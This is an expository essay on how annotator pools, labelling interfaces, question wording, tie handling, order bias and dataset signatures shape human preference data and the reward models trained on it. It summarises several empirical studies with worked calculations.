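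The best source for an experiment that trains models on different groups' ratings is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,095people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses from a shared pool of 1,761 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and a single model with no safety training wrote all the responses, so differences between groups could not come from different topics or response models.

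Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. The 18% difference reported in the abstract is a difference in odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain toxicity level, a man's chance is about 45%. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Country, an obvious way to define an annotator pool, made no significant difference to the ratings for any of the five qualities, even though the Germans read translations.

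The researchers then used direct preference optimization to fine-tune seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on average. That difference is about a seventh of the 0.242 drop in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. Models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', and 0.046 higher when trained on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants'.

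This is good evidence that differences between groups persist after training. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because Ali and colleagues collected ratings of single responses. A rater's generosity affects those ratings, whereas it cancels out when one person compares two answers. Black and conservative participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings then scored lower on it. Leniency could explain this, since ratings from people who are content with the existing responses would do little to change them. The scores also came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so if a group judges emotional awareness differently from GPT-4o-mini, models trained on that group's ratings will seem to have learned less of it.

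People within a group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups.

### Demographics or the individual?

Two groups can differ on average even when knowing someone's group does little to predict that person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on five collections of texts that 2,614 American annotators had rated for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, a code unique to that annotator, or both.

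For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the annotator's individual code improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the code alone. For new annotators, neither helped noticeably. The model had never seen their codes, so those couldn't have helped, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

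The gains from demographics came mostly from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so that the description identified them individually. For annotators who shared a common profile, the description brought no consistent gain.

Annotators rated single texts, so a code could also help by showing who rates generously, which matters less in preference pairs. Orlikowski and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, which found demographics more useful than individual codes. Still, the main finding implies that a pool balanced to match the user population in age, gender, race and education can still differ from it in taste.

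### Whose opinions do existing reward models match?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, approached the question from the other end, by comparing finished reward models with opinion surveys. Seven open reward models scored every possible answer to questions from American surveys and from PRISM. To compare the models with people, Elle converted the scores into shares:

share of answer c = exp( r(q, c) ) / Σ exp( r(q, c′) )

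where q is the question and the sum runs over all its answers. An alignment value of 1 means that these shares equal the shares of people who chose each answer.

Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. Alignment varied more between models than between demographic groups. But the ranking of groups by alignment was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American surveys. The models aligned most closely with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a particular group in the prompt hardly brought the scores closer to that group's opinions.

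The size of the score gaps complicates these results. If one reward model scores an answer one point above the only alternative and another scores it ten points above, the answer's share is 73% in the first model and nearly 100% in the second, although both rank it first. A reward model with small gaps therefore produces fairly even shares, and it will look close to any group whose members are evenly divided. Elle didn't trace the matches back to the annotators, and a reward model's preferences may come from its base language model. The seven models are also old, since most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024.

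### When is a difference an error?

Some labels are wrong by any standard. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits because they failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes or gave suspiciously uniform answers. An attention check, such as an instruction to select "Neutral", has the same correct answer whatever the participant's politics, so it can detect carelessness without penalising unusual opinions.

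Repeating a question can also help, because people are unlikely to repeat an accidental click but should mostly repeat a real preference. Repetition doesn't catch a consistent misunderstanding, though. In HH-RLHF's red-teaming, workers had to pick the more harmful response. A worker who thought they should pick the safer one would have given consistently reversed labels, which alone would look like an unusual preference. Asking people to explain a few of their choices would reveal the mistake.

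A stable difference between people who understood the task is a disagreement. Whether it counts as an error in the data depends on what the annotators were there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and one of their hiring criteria was agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%.
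- **Evidence.** Annotators tell the designers something that they don't already know. It can be a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, or it can be what a community thinks. Coyne puts HH-RLHF here, partly because Anthropic did not screen its workers for agreement.
- **Authority.** Annotators have the right to decide because they represent the people whom the decision affects, rather like a small legislature. A single crowdworker has no such right. A random or representative group may have it, if the developer also agrees to be bound by the result.

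Suppose a pool of women and a pool of men judge the same joke, and 50% of the women call it toxic, compared with 45% of the men.

| What the labels are for | What the five-point gap means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension: applying a company rule | At least one pool is misapplying the rule | Check both pools against the designers' labels, and correct or exclude |
| Evidence about the public's views | Part of the quantity being measured | Weight women and men by their share of the public |
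| Evidence about a fact, such as whether the joke drives women away | One pool may know more than the other | Find out which, and give it more weight |
| Authority: a representative panel decides | Members of the panel disagree | Count every vote under a rule fixed in advance |

Forcing both pools to the same rate would be sensible in the first row, but in the second row the corrected rate would match the public's views only by chance. The usual quality checks also have to be interpreted differently in each row. Low agreement between annotators is a bad sign if they are applying a rule, but if they are reporting the views of a divided public, some disagreement is expected and very high agreement would be a bad sign.

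Coyne argues that developers often mix the roles without noticing. For example, OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks this is likely to leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or public opinion. OpenAI also defined the three words and explained how to weigh them against each other, so annotators had less to guess. But where annotators do understand their role differently, some of the disagreement in their labels will come from how they interpret the task rather than how they judge the answers.

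### Keep the differences or remove them?

The best argument for keeping differences between annotators is that removing them is hard to undo. A developer who stores only the majority vote can't recover the minority's view, while one who stores every individual label can still take an average or a majority vote later. Because tastes are stable, majority voting would also repeatedly overrule the same people, such as annotators who prefer paragraphs when most prefer other formatting. Coyne calls the failure to protect such groups when ethics requires it "majoritarian collapse".

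Ali and colleagues also argue that keeping disagreement makes models safer. Training on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, against 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the responses on which all raters agreed. But raters agreed on only about 15% of responses, so the last version had very little training data. Averaging the ratings of each response reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, although an average doesn't show who disagreed. The experiment supports keeping graded ratings and plenty of data more than it supports keeping minority views as such.

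The case for removing differences between pools is that training on their combined labels produces a compromise between their tastes, rather than representing each pool separately. That compromise depends on how many labels each vendor delivered and on who happens to ask similar questions, not on a decision about whom the product should serve. Accountability is another reason to remove differences in some areas. A company that sets a rule about dangerous instructions should answer for it, and can't do so convincingly if the rule's meaning varies with the annotators it hired that month.

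Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. The company could decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge facts, and a representative panel could decide how to handle political controversies. This seems better than handling all differences between annotators the same way, although somebody must still decide how much each label counts when labels conflict.

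It also helps to separate a pool's difference from the disagreement inside it. An annotator's slope can be written as

β_a = β + p_k + d_a

where β is the overall average, p_k is how far the average of pool k departs from it, and d_a is how far annotator a departs from the pool's average. Removing p_k leaves every d_a in place. If most variation is between individuals, as the work on demographics suggests, this sacrifices little real disagreement. It would sacrifice a great deal if the pools were a religious and a secular community with different ideas of a comforting reply, because p_k would then be the very thing that the communities disagree about.

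Hierarchical models can estimate p_k and d_a together, but the estimates don't show why p_k differs from zero. If one vendor supplies all the women through one interface and another supplies all the men through a different one, p_k includes the effects of both gender and interface, and no analysis of those labels alone can separate the two.

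## How much does the interface change the recorded preference?

Annotator pools often differ in interface as well as in people, because each vendor or dataset has its own. Lambert lists as an open question whether an interface's effect can be measured in preference data. A few researchers have tried to measure it by showing people the same material in two ways. Left-right order matters little for human annotators, but the choice between rating and comparing matters more and is harder to correct for.

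### Rating one response or comparing two

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the early experiment. People rated single responses on a scale from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4. The two formats gave these combinations on 500 pairs:

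| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Response 1 rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Response 2 rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agree on the diagonal, which holds 40.6% of pairs, and disagree on the other 59.4%. (The introduction gives 58% for people, but in the tables that figure belongs to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which labelled 42,000 pairs in the same two formats.)

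Ties account for most of the disagreement between the two formats. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while in only 14.2% the two formats produced opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time.

Much of this may be ordinary disagreement that has little to do with format. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three other people's, giving half credit when only one of the two was "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one involves a majority vote, but they give no sign that switching formats adds much disagreement beyond what already exists between people. The pairs on which the formats conflicted were also closer in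 quality, and people disagreed more about them within the comparison format.

Some reversals do look like an effect of whether people were asked to rate responses or compare them. In one example, people comparing two responses chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while those rating it marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which ratings favour density and comparisons favour accuracy, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

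### When the test has the same format as the training data

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, this time using GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels because they had too few human ones. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. People then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

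When people compared responses directly, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time. Selecting responses with the ratings-trained model raised this to 39.2%, and using the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. The comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead therefore disappeared under ratings. The ratings-trained model's 0.7-point lead is too small to be meaningful, because with 553 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about two points.

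The experiment therefore only half supports the usual summary that each format favours the model trained on it. It does show that a developer could have reached a different conclusion about which reward model was better by changing the evaluation form. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the difference in training loss is an unlikely explanation.

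All three language models in the experiment are now very old, and Alpaca's responses were limited to 128 tokens when the labels were collected. Later tests have compared the labels themselves. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds pairwise comparisons to the rated responses in HelpSteer2. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. In 7.4% of samples, the scores differed by at least one point but the comparison showed no preference.

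Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a cleaner test, although on pictures instead of text. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. They both rated each painting from 1 to 5 and compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement between experts on the order of the paintings, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and it was still higher when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

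Comparisons can't measure how good a painting is in absolute terms, which is also why a reward model's offset is undetermined. Zhao and colleagues used paintings with closely matching ratings as fixed points for the scale. Without these fixed points, two standard ways of turning comparisons into scores produced noticeably different results.

### How ties and scales change the strength of a label

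A rating scale creates ties when it is too coarse or when too many responses score near the top. About 80% of the ratings in Bansal and colleagues' data were above 4, and people gave many responses the maximum of 7. Two responses that both get a 7 are tied, even if anyone comparing them would see a difference. When people compared the pairs that had tied on ratings, they chose a winner in two thirds of them.

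Adding a tie button to a comparison can make the reward model learn too large a difference between responses if developers discard the ties. Suppose that response A leads B by one point, so that a forced choice gives A 73% of the time. With a tie button, suppose annotators choose a response only if it seems better by at least one point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose A with probability σ(1 − 1) = 50% and B with probability σ(−1 − 1) = 12%, and call the remaining 38% a tie. Developers usually discard ties before training, as Bansal and colleagues did. A then wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of 1.43 points instead of 1.

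Two batches from people with identical tastes can therefore have different slopes if only one interface had a tie button. Discarding the ties keeps the responses in the same order but makes the preferences look stronger. Dropping weak preferences from a graded scale, as Bai and colleagues did for HH-RLHF, can inflate slopes in the same way. The size of the effect depends on how people use the button. If they pressed it without regard to which response was ahead, discarding the ties would leave the learned difference at 1.

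Instructions also affect the recorded preference. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, told annotators to pick the better of two good answers and to choose "both are equal" only if necessary. It also told them to choose that option when both answers were garbage or they couldn't analyse them. A tie in such data can therefore mean that the annotator had no preference, thought both answers were bad, or couldn't judge them. Chatbot Arena at least partly separates these cases with its "both are bad" button.

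### The wording of the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people compare options. Participants first learned the scoring rules for a van moving around a grid. The van lost points for each step, gained points for coins and earned 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then saw two short stretches of driving and chose one.

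People can reasonably prefer either the stretch that has earned more points so far, which the researchers call partial return, or the stretch with better decisions. Decisions are measured by regret, the number of points the van lost through its choices compared with the best possible route. In the researchers' example, a person judging by partial return prefers winning a lottery to losing it, while a person judging by regret considers buying the ticket a mistake.

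The researchers tried three interventions, each aimed at one of the two standards, and randomly assigned participants to groups. The first showed the relevant quantity beside each stretch without telling participants to use it. The second taught participants to calculate that quantity and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target standard.

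| Intervention | Participants per group | Target standard | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | 42–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| New question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

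Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return by about ten points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" changed almost nothing, perhaps because people already tended to judge by that standard. In a follow-up where some moves had random outcomes, a question meant to elicit a third standard had the unintended effect of shifting choices significantly towards regret.

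The training result also partly reflects wording. Trained participants got a different question as well as lessons, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons. They could also apply the standard without agreeing with it, so their labels recorded the rule they had learned more faithfully than their own opinion. When asked how often they agreed that a higher score so far made a path better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

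The training and wording groups were very small, and the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment for poor comprehension or attention. The significance tests also treat each choice as a data point, so nine participants supply over 400. The effect sizes are a poor guide to chatbots, because partial return and regret mostly coincide when people judge a single response. But the wording of the question can still affect the preferences people record for chatbot responses. HH-RLHF's workers picked the more helpful answer, while Arena's visitors vote for whichever they like better, and a polite refusal could easily do differently under the two questions.

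### What else is on the screen

An interface also influences what annotators notice. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a new screen on six trained annotators at Google who had helped design it. On the old screen, the annotators picked the best of five summaries of an article. On the new one, they could click a word to highlight it in the article and all the summaries, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked.

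Agreement on the best summary fell from an average Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Unfamiliarity explains part of the drop, since the annotators had used the old screen for six months and kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Ranking several summaries is also harder than picking one, so the highlighting tool may not have caused any of the drop. All six annotators called the tool useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. A new feature can therefore leave annotators in the same pool working with different interfaces in practice.

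Annotators' beliefs about what their labels are for can also change how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they thought the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### Does inconsistency mean that there is no preference?

If the form of a question can change the answer, some people may have had no preference until they were asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common, especially on questions of value. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical material. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

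That figure needs some care because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs and reports that 55% are inconsistent. That pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt, since PRISM showed people up to four at once, and scoring different responses differently is not inconsistent.

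The 44 exact repeats are more convincing, with scores that differed by 35 points on average. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 as replies to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 they had made one up on the spot from whatever seemed important. As the researchers say, these are interpretations of the content, because nobody can tell from the scores alone what a person was thinking.

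Some of the swings also have a simpler explanation, which is that PRISM's participants rated responses on an unnumbered slider, often with other responses on the screen. The same bare greeting may deserve a higher score beside three broken responses than beside three warmer ones. If someone scores everything 40 points lower on a bad day, their ratings become inconsistent, but the preference pairs derived from them stay the same because the shift cancels within each pair.

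People who prefer one response to another can still choose inconsistently between them. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people sometimes choose the response they like less. If someone picks A with probability p, two independent choices will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for a person who picks A 90% of the time and 50% for someone with no preference. On 20 repeated pairs, we would expect about four conflicts from the first person and ten from the second, so a modest number of repeats could tell them apart. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to annotation costs. They accept that a 75% preference is weak but real, and are concerned with answers that contain no preference or depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording.

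Those two problems have different consequences for a reward model, as another of their analyses illustrates. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings from 100 people, they compared prompts that made the same request in different words. For one pair about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average rating moved by only 1.1 points. The individual swings nearly cancelled. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% had such gaps and the average moved by 14.9 points. More annotators would reduce the first kind of variation, but not the second. (The reactor prompts also differ slightly in what they ask for, so some of that shift may be sensible.)

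The result about removing inconsistent raters also comes from PluriHarms, not PRISM. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, and excluding the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But PluriHarms measures inconsistency as the variance in a person's ratings of prompts on the same theme, relative to the variance in their ratings of random prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe examples of the same harm would therefore score as less consistent than someone who rates them all 95.

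The changed verdicts also come partly from small samples. In simulations with panels of five, using only the less inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the more inconsistent ones changed it on 11. Filtering annotators this way clearly affects whose standard of harm the data record. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would produce a better reward model.

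### Left-right order, and why scales have no equivalent cure

People who have no preference still have to click on something, and position may decide for them. We can write this as a constant λ added to the log-odds of choosing the left response:

P(left preferred) = σ( r(x, left) − r(x, right) + λ )

If λ is 0.2, annotators choose the left of two equally good responses 55% of the time. If the left response is two points better, λ raises its chance of being chosen only from 88% to 90%. Order should therefore matter most when the responses are close in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern for language models acting as judges.

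Order bias is small in people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, which corresponds to a λ of about −0.1. That gap may not be order bias, since stronger models may have written more of the second responses. PARIKSHA's annotators saw 10% of pairs again in reverse order, and on average over 90% of their verdicts stayed the same. *Polyrating* (2024) estimates that a favourable position is worth 2.7 ± 2.4 rating points with human judges and about 38 points with language models as judges. If these are Elo points on the chess scale, the response in the favourable position would win an otherwise even comparison 50.4% of the time with human judges and 55.4% with language models.

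A reward model scores each response separately, and its input doesn't include the response's position on the screen, so order bias can affect the scores only if position correlates with something in the text. If a developer always shows the new model's responses on the left, the reward model will attribute the order bias λ to that model's style. Adding a copy of each pair to the training data, with the responses swapped and the label adjusted to match, doesn't help, because the copy records the same winner.

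Randomising the order during collection does help. If A is better than B by d points and appears on each side half the time, then

P(A preferred) = ½ · σ(d + λ) + ½ · σ(d − λ)

When d is zero, the two terms add up to exactly 50% for any λ, so order can't create a preference between equal responses. When d is positive the result is always above 50%, so order can't reverse a preference either. It can only pull the result towards 50%. For a true difference of one point:

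| λ | A wins on the left | A wins on the right | Average | Difference the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 69% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 |

At the levels of order bias found in people, the loss is negligible. A batch with a very strong order bias would resemble one from careless annotators, with the same ranking but smaller slopes. Developers can recover that loss by recording each response's position and estimating λ along with the scores. *DIAL* (2026) similarly estimates the order effects of language-model judges separately before fitting their verdicts to human preferences.

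Randomising the order of the responses works because swapping them turns λ into −λ, and we know the correct value is zero. Rating and comparing are not opposites in this way. Suppose that dense writing has a slope of +0.5 when people compare responses and −0.3 when they rate them. If a developer assigns the formats at random in equal numbers and pools the pairs, the reward model learns a compromise of about +0.1, as it would from two annotator pools. The true slope could be +0.5, −0.3 or something else, and randomising the format can't show which.

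Random assignment to formats, ideally with shared items, would still measure the gap between them. The developer then has to choose the question that matches how the product will be used. Comparisons suit a system that picks the best of 16 responses, but a system that must also decide whether the best one is good enough to show needs ratings.

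## What marks do prompt source, response models and collection period leave?

Annotators and interfaces influence how people judge response pairs, but the pairs themselves also differ between collections. A reward model takes these pairs as input, and it can apply one batch's slope to some prompts and another batch's slope to others only if the batch is identifiable from the text, as it usually is in the public datasets.

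### Recognising a dataset from its users' messages

Torralba and Efros devised the standard test for images in 2011 and called it "Name That Dataset". A model predicts which dataset a photograph came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three large web collections. Their network classified 84.7% of new images correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they split a single dataset at random, a network could tell the parts apart only by memorising individual images. High accuracy on new examples is therefore good evidence that the sources differ.

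*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) applied the test to English chatbot conversations from seven datasets. Two of them, HH-RLHF and Arena 140K, contain preference labels. The others are LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 log from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena; two releases of WildChat, a log of a free chatbot service; and ShareGPT and ShareChat, which contain conversations that users made public. PRISM was too small to include.

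The researchers first deleted anything that would have made the task trivial, such as the name placeholders in 28% of LMSYS conversations and the redaction tags in half of ShareChat's. They also replaced every chatbot response with the same placeholder, so only the users' messages remained. They ran these messages through Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model, and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations.

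The classifier named the right dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. It recognised 86% of the conversations from HH-RLHF but only 26% of those from the larger WildChat release, which it mostly confused with the smaller WildChat release. When choosing only between Arena and HH-RLHF, it was right 96.5% of the time.

Suh and Chang didn't change Qwen's parameters, so the information about the source was already in its representations. Reward models usually start from pretrained language models too, so they only have to learn to use a difference that the underlying model already represents, rather than learn to recognise a dataset from scratch.

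To find out where the information was, the researchers varied the input on a three-way choice between WildChat, LMSYS and ShareChat:

| What the classifier could read | Accuracy (guessing gives 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Number of turns and of user words | 38.8% |
| First user message only | 68.8% |
| All user messages in lower case | 71.9% |
| All user messages | 72.5% |
| All user messages, with placeholders and tags left in | 78.7% |
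| All user messages and the chatbot's responses | 94.2% |

The opening request alone gives nearly the full accuracy, while length and capital letters contribute little. Training on 400 conversations from each dataset instead of 40,000 still gave 65.3% accuracy.

Topic accounts for little of the difference between datasets. Suh and Chang had a language model sort conversations by subject, by what the user wanted done and by how later messages followed from earlier ones. They then selected subsets in which two datasets had the same mix of categories, average number of turns and average message length. Accuracy at telling WildChat from LMSYS fell from 78.7% to 74.9%, and accuracy on the other two pairs fell by 3.0 and 6.0 points. The categories are broad ("Technology" is one of nine topics), so matched datasets can still differ in subject within a category. But balancing two batches by topic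 at this level will probably leave most of the difference between them.

HH-RLHF probably stands out because its prompts are formulaic. Suh and Chang also trained language models to imitate the users of each dataset. The imitator trained on HH-RLHF predicted its own users' words more easily than any other imitator predicted theirs, but it was the worst at predicting the users of every other dataset. The imitators also reproduced the marks of their training data: a classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified which of two datasets an imitator was trained on 59–75% of the time, even when both imitators had the same goals and talked to the same chatbot.

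The earlier calculation about two annotator pools with opposite tastes in formatting used an invented figure of 90% for how often a guess based on the prompt identified the pool. The table below replaces that figure with these measured accuracies and keeps the invented tastes, +1 and −1 on the log-odds scale.

| If the pools' prompts differ as much as those of | Accuracy of the guess | Slopes that the reward model would apply |
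|---|---|---|
| The two WildChat releases | 62.8% | +0.24 and −0.24 |
| LMSYS (2023) and Arena (2025) | 77.4% | +0.52 and −0.52 |
| ShareChat and ShareGPT | 86.8% | +0.71 and −0.71 |
| Arena and HH-RLHF | 96.5% | +0.92 and −0.92 |

The calculation treats every guess as equally certain, and only the last row compares two datasets that both have preference labels, Arena and HH-RLHF. The made-up figure of 90% was too low for that pair. A reward model trained on both datasets could keep the preferences it learns from each almost completely separate.

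### Response models are recognisable by their prose

Giving the classifier the chatbots' responses raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 94.2%, partly because each dataset contains different chatbots. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) controlled for the prompts by giving the same ones to five chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A classifier identified which chatbot wrote a new response with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

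Response models leave their marks mostly in the choice of words. Accuracy in telling the models apart hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each response, and it stayed above 90% when another language model had rephrased or translated the text. Length and formatting matter less. For four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text. PRISM's 50-word limit therefore probably reduced the influence of length on the ratings without making its 21 models hard to tell apart.

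Even models that differ only in random seed write slightly differently. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same data, changing only the seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. A classifier identified the right model 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The effect is faint, since the classifier needed a million samples from each model, and these were base models with no chat training. Sun and colleagues found that changing how a single model samples its words also leaves very little trace. Their classifiers were 50% to 60% accurate on two-way choices. A developer who adjusts the sampling temperature between two batches changes the responses far less than one who switches to another company's model.

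A recognisable style affects a reward model only if it helps to predict which response wins. It would help on Chatbot Arena. In the vote log that Chen and colleagues analysed, the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes between models of clearly different strength, so anyone who could recognise both models and knew their overall rankings could predict two thirds of those votes without judging the answers. This is impossible in Community Alignment because one model wrote every response, but the way the researchers prompted that model left different marks.

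### What a dataset can measure and what its labels express

A classifier can show that two datasets differ, but not how. Movva and colleagues developed a method that describes the differences in words and then checks which ones affect the labels. They applied it to seven datasets: Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Reddit comments of Stanford Human Preferences, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the open language model Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding.

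The method has three steps:

1. **Find the differences.** An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few ingredients, in this case about four out of 32.
2. **Describe them.** A language model reads five pairs in which an ingredient is especially strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep it only if the result correlates significantly with the ingredient.
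3. **Relate them to the labels.** A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

The first two steps, which don't use the labels, describe what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features on which paired responses differ often enough for people to express a view. The third step finds the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict the choice. Responses can differ often on a feature that doesn't predict the choice. In 14% of Community Alignment's pairs, only one response recommends minimalist, budget-friendly options, but this has no detectable effect on which response people choose.

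The short list of features predicts labels better in some datasets than in others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.700 on Arena, close to the 0.716 of a reward model trained on the full text. On HH-RLHF, they scored 0.587, compared with 0.789 for the reward model. The feature list therefore leaves out most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF, as does any comparison that relies on the list.

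### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Across the datasets, people prefer direct, relevant answers, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some contradict each other. Each figure below is the difference between a response's predicted win rate when only it has the feature and when only the other response has it.

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate | Share of pairs that differ in it |
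|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | Arena | −31 points | 16% |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | HH-RLHF | −14 points | 9% |
| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 points | 10% |
| Has a neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 points | 10% |
| Gives a definitive answer | Reddit | +8 points | 12% |
| Asserts definitive opinions | PRISM | −8 points | 22% |

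These features come from separate analyses of each dataset, so their definitions don't match exactly. For a stricter comparison, the researchers chose twelve features and took 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. A language model then judged which response in each pair showed more of each feature. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Emphasising harms and negative consequences raised it on Reddit and lowered it in Community Alignment. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. In general, Reddit and Arena resembled each other and differed from the three datasets with paid annotators.

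The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. The researchers used only the best and worst response to each PRISM prompt, and only Reddit pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many votes as the other. Dropping close comparisons makes preferences look stronger, as happens when developers discard ties. The researchers also picked twelve features that they found interesting, so these features can't be used to estimate how common reversals are.

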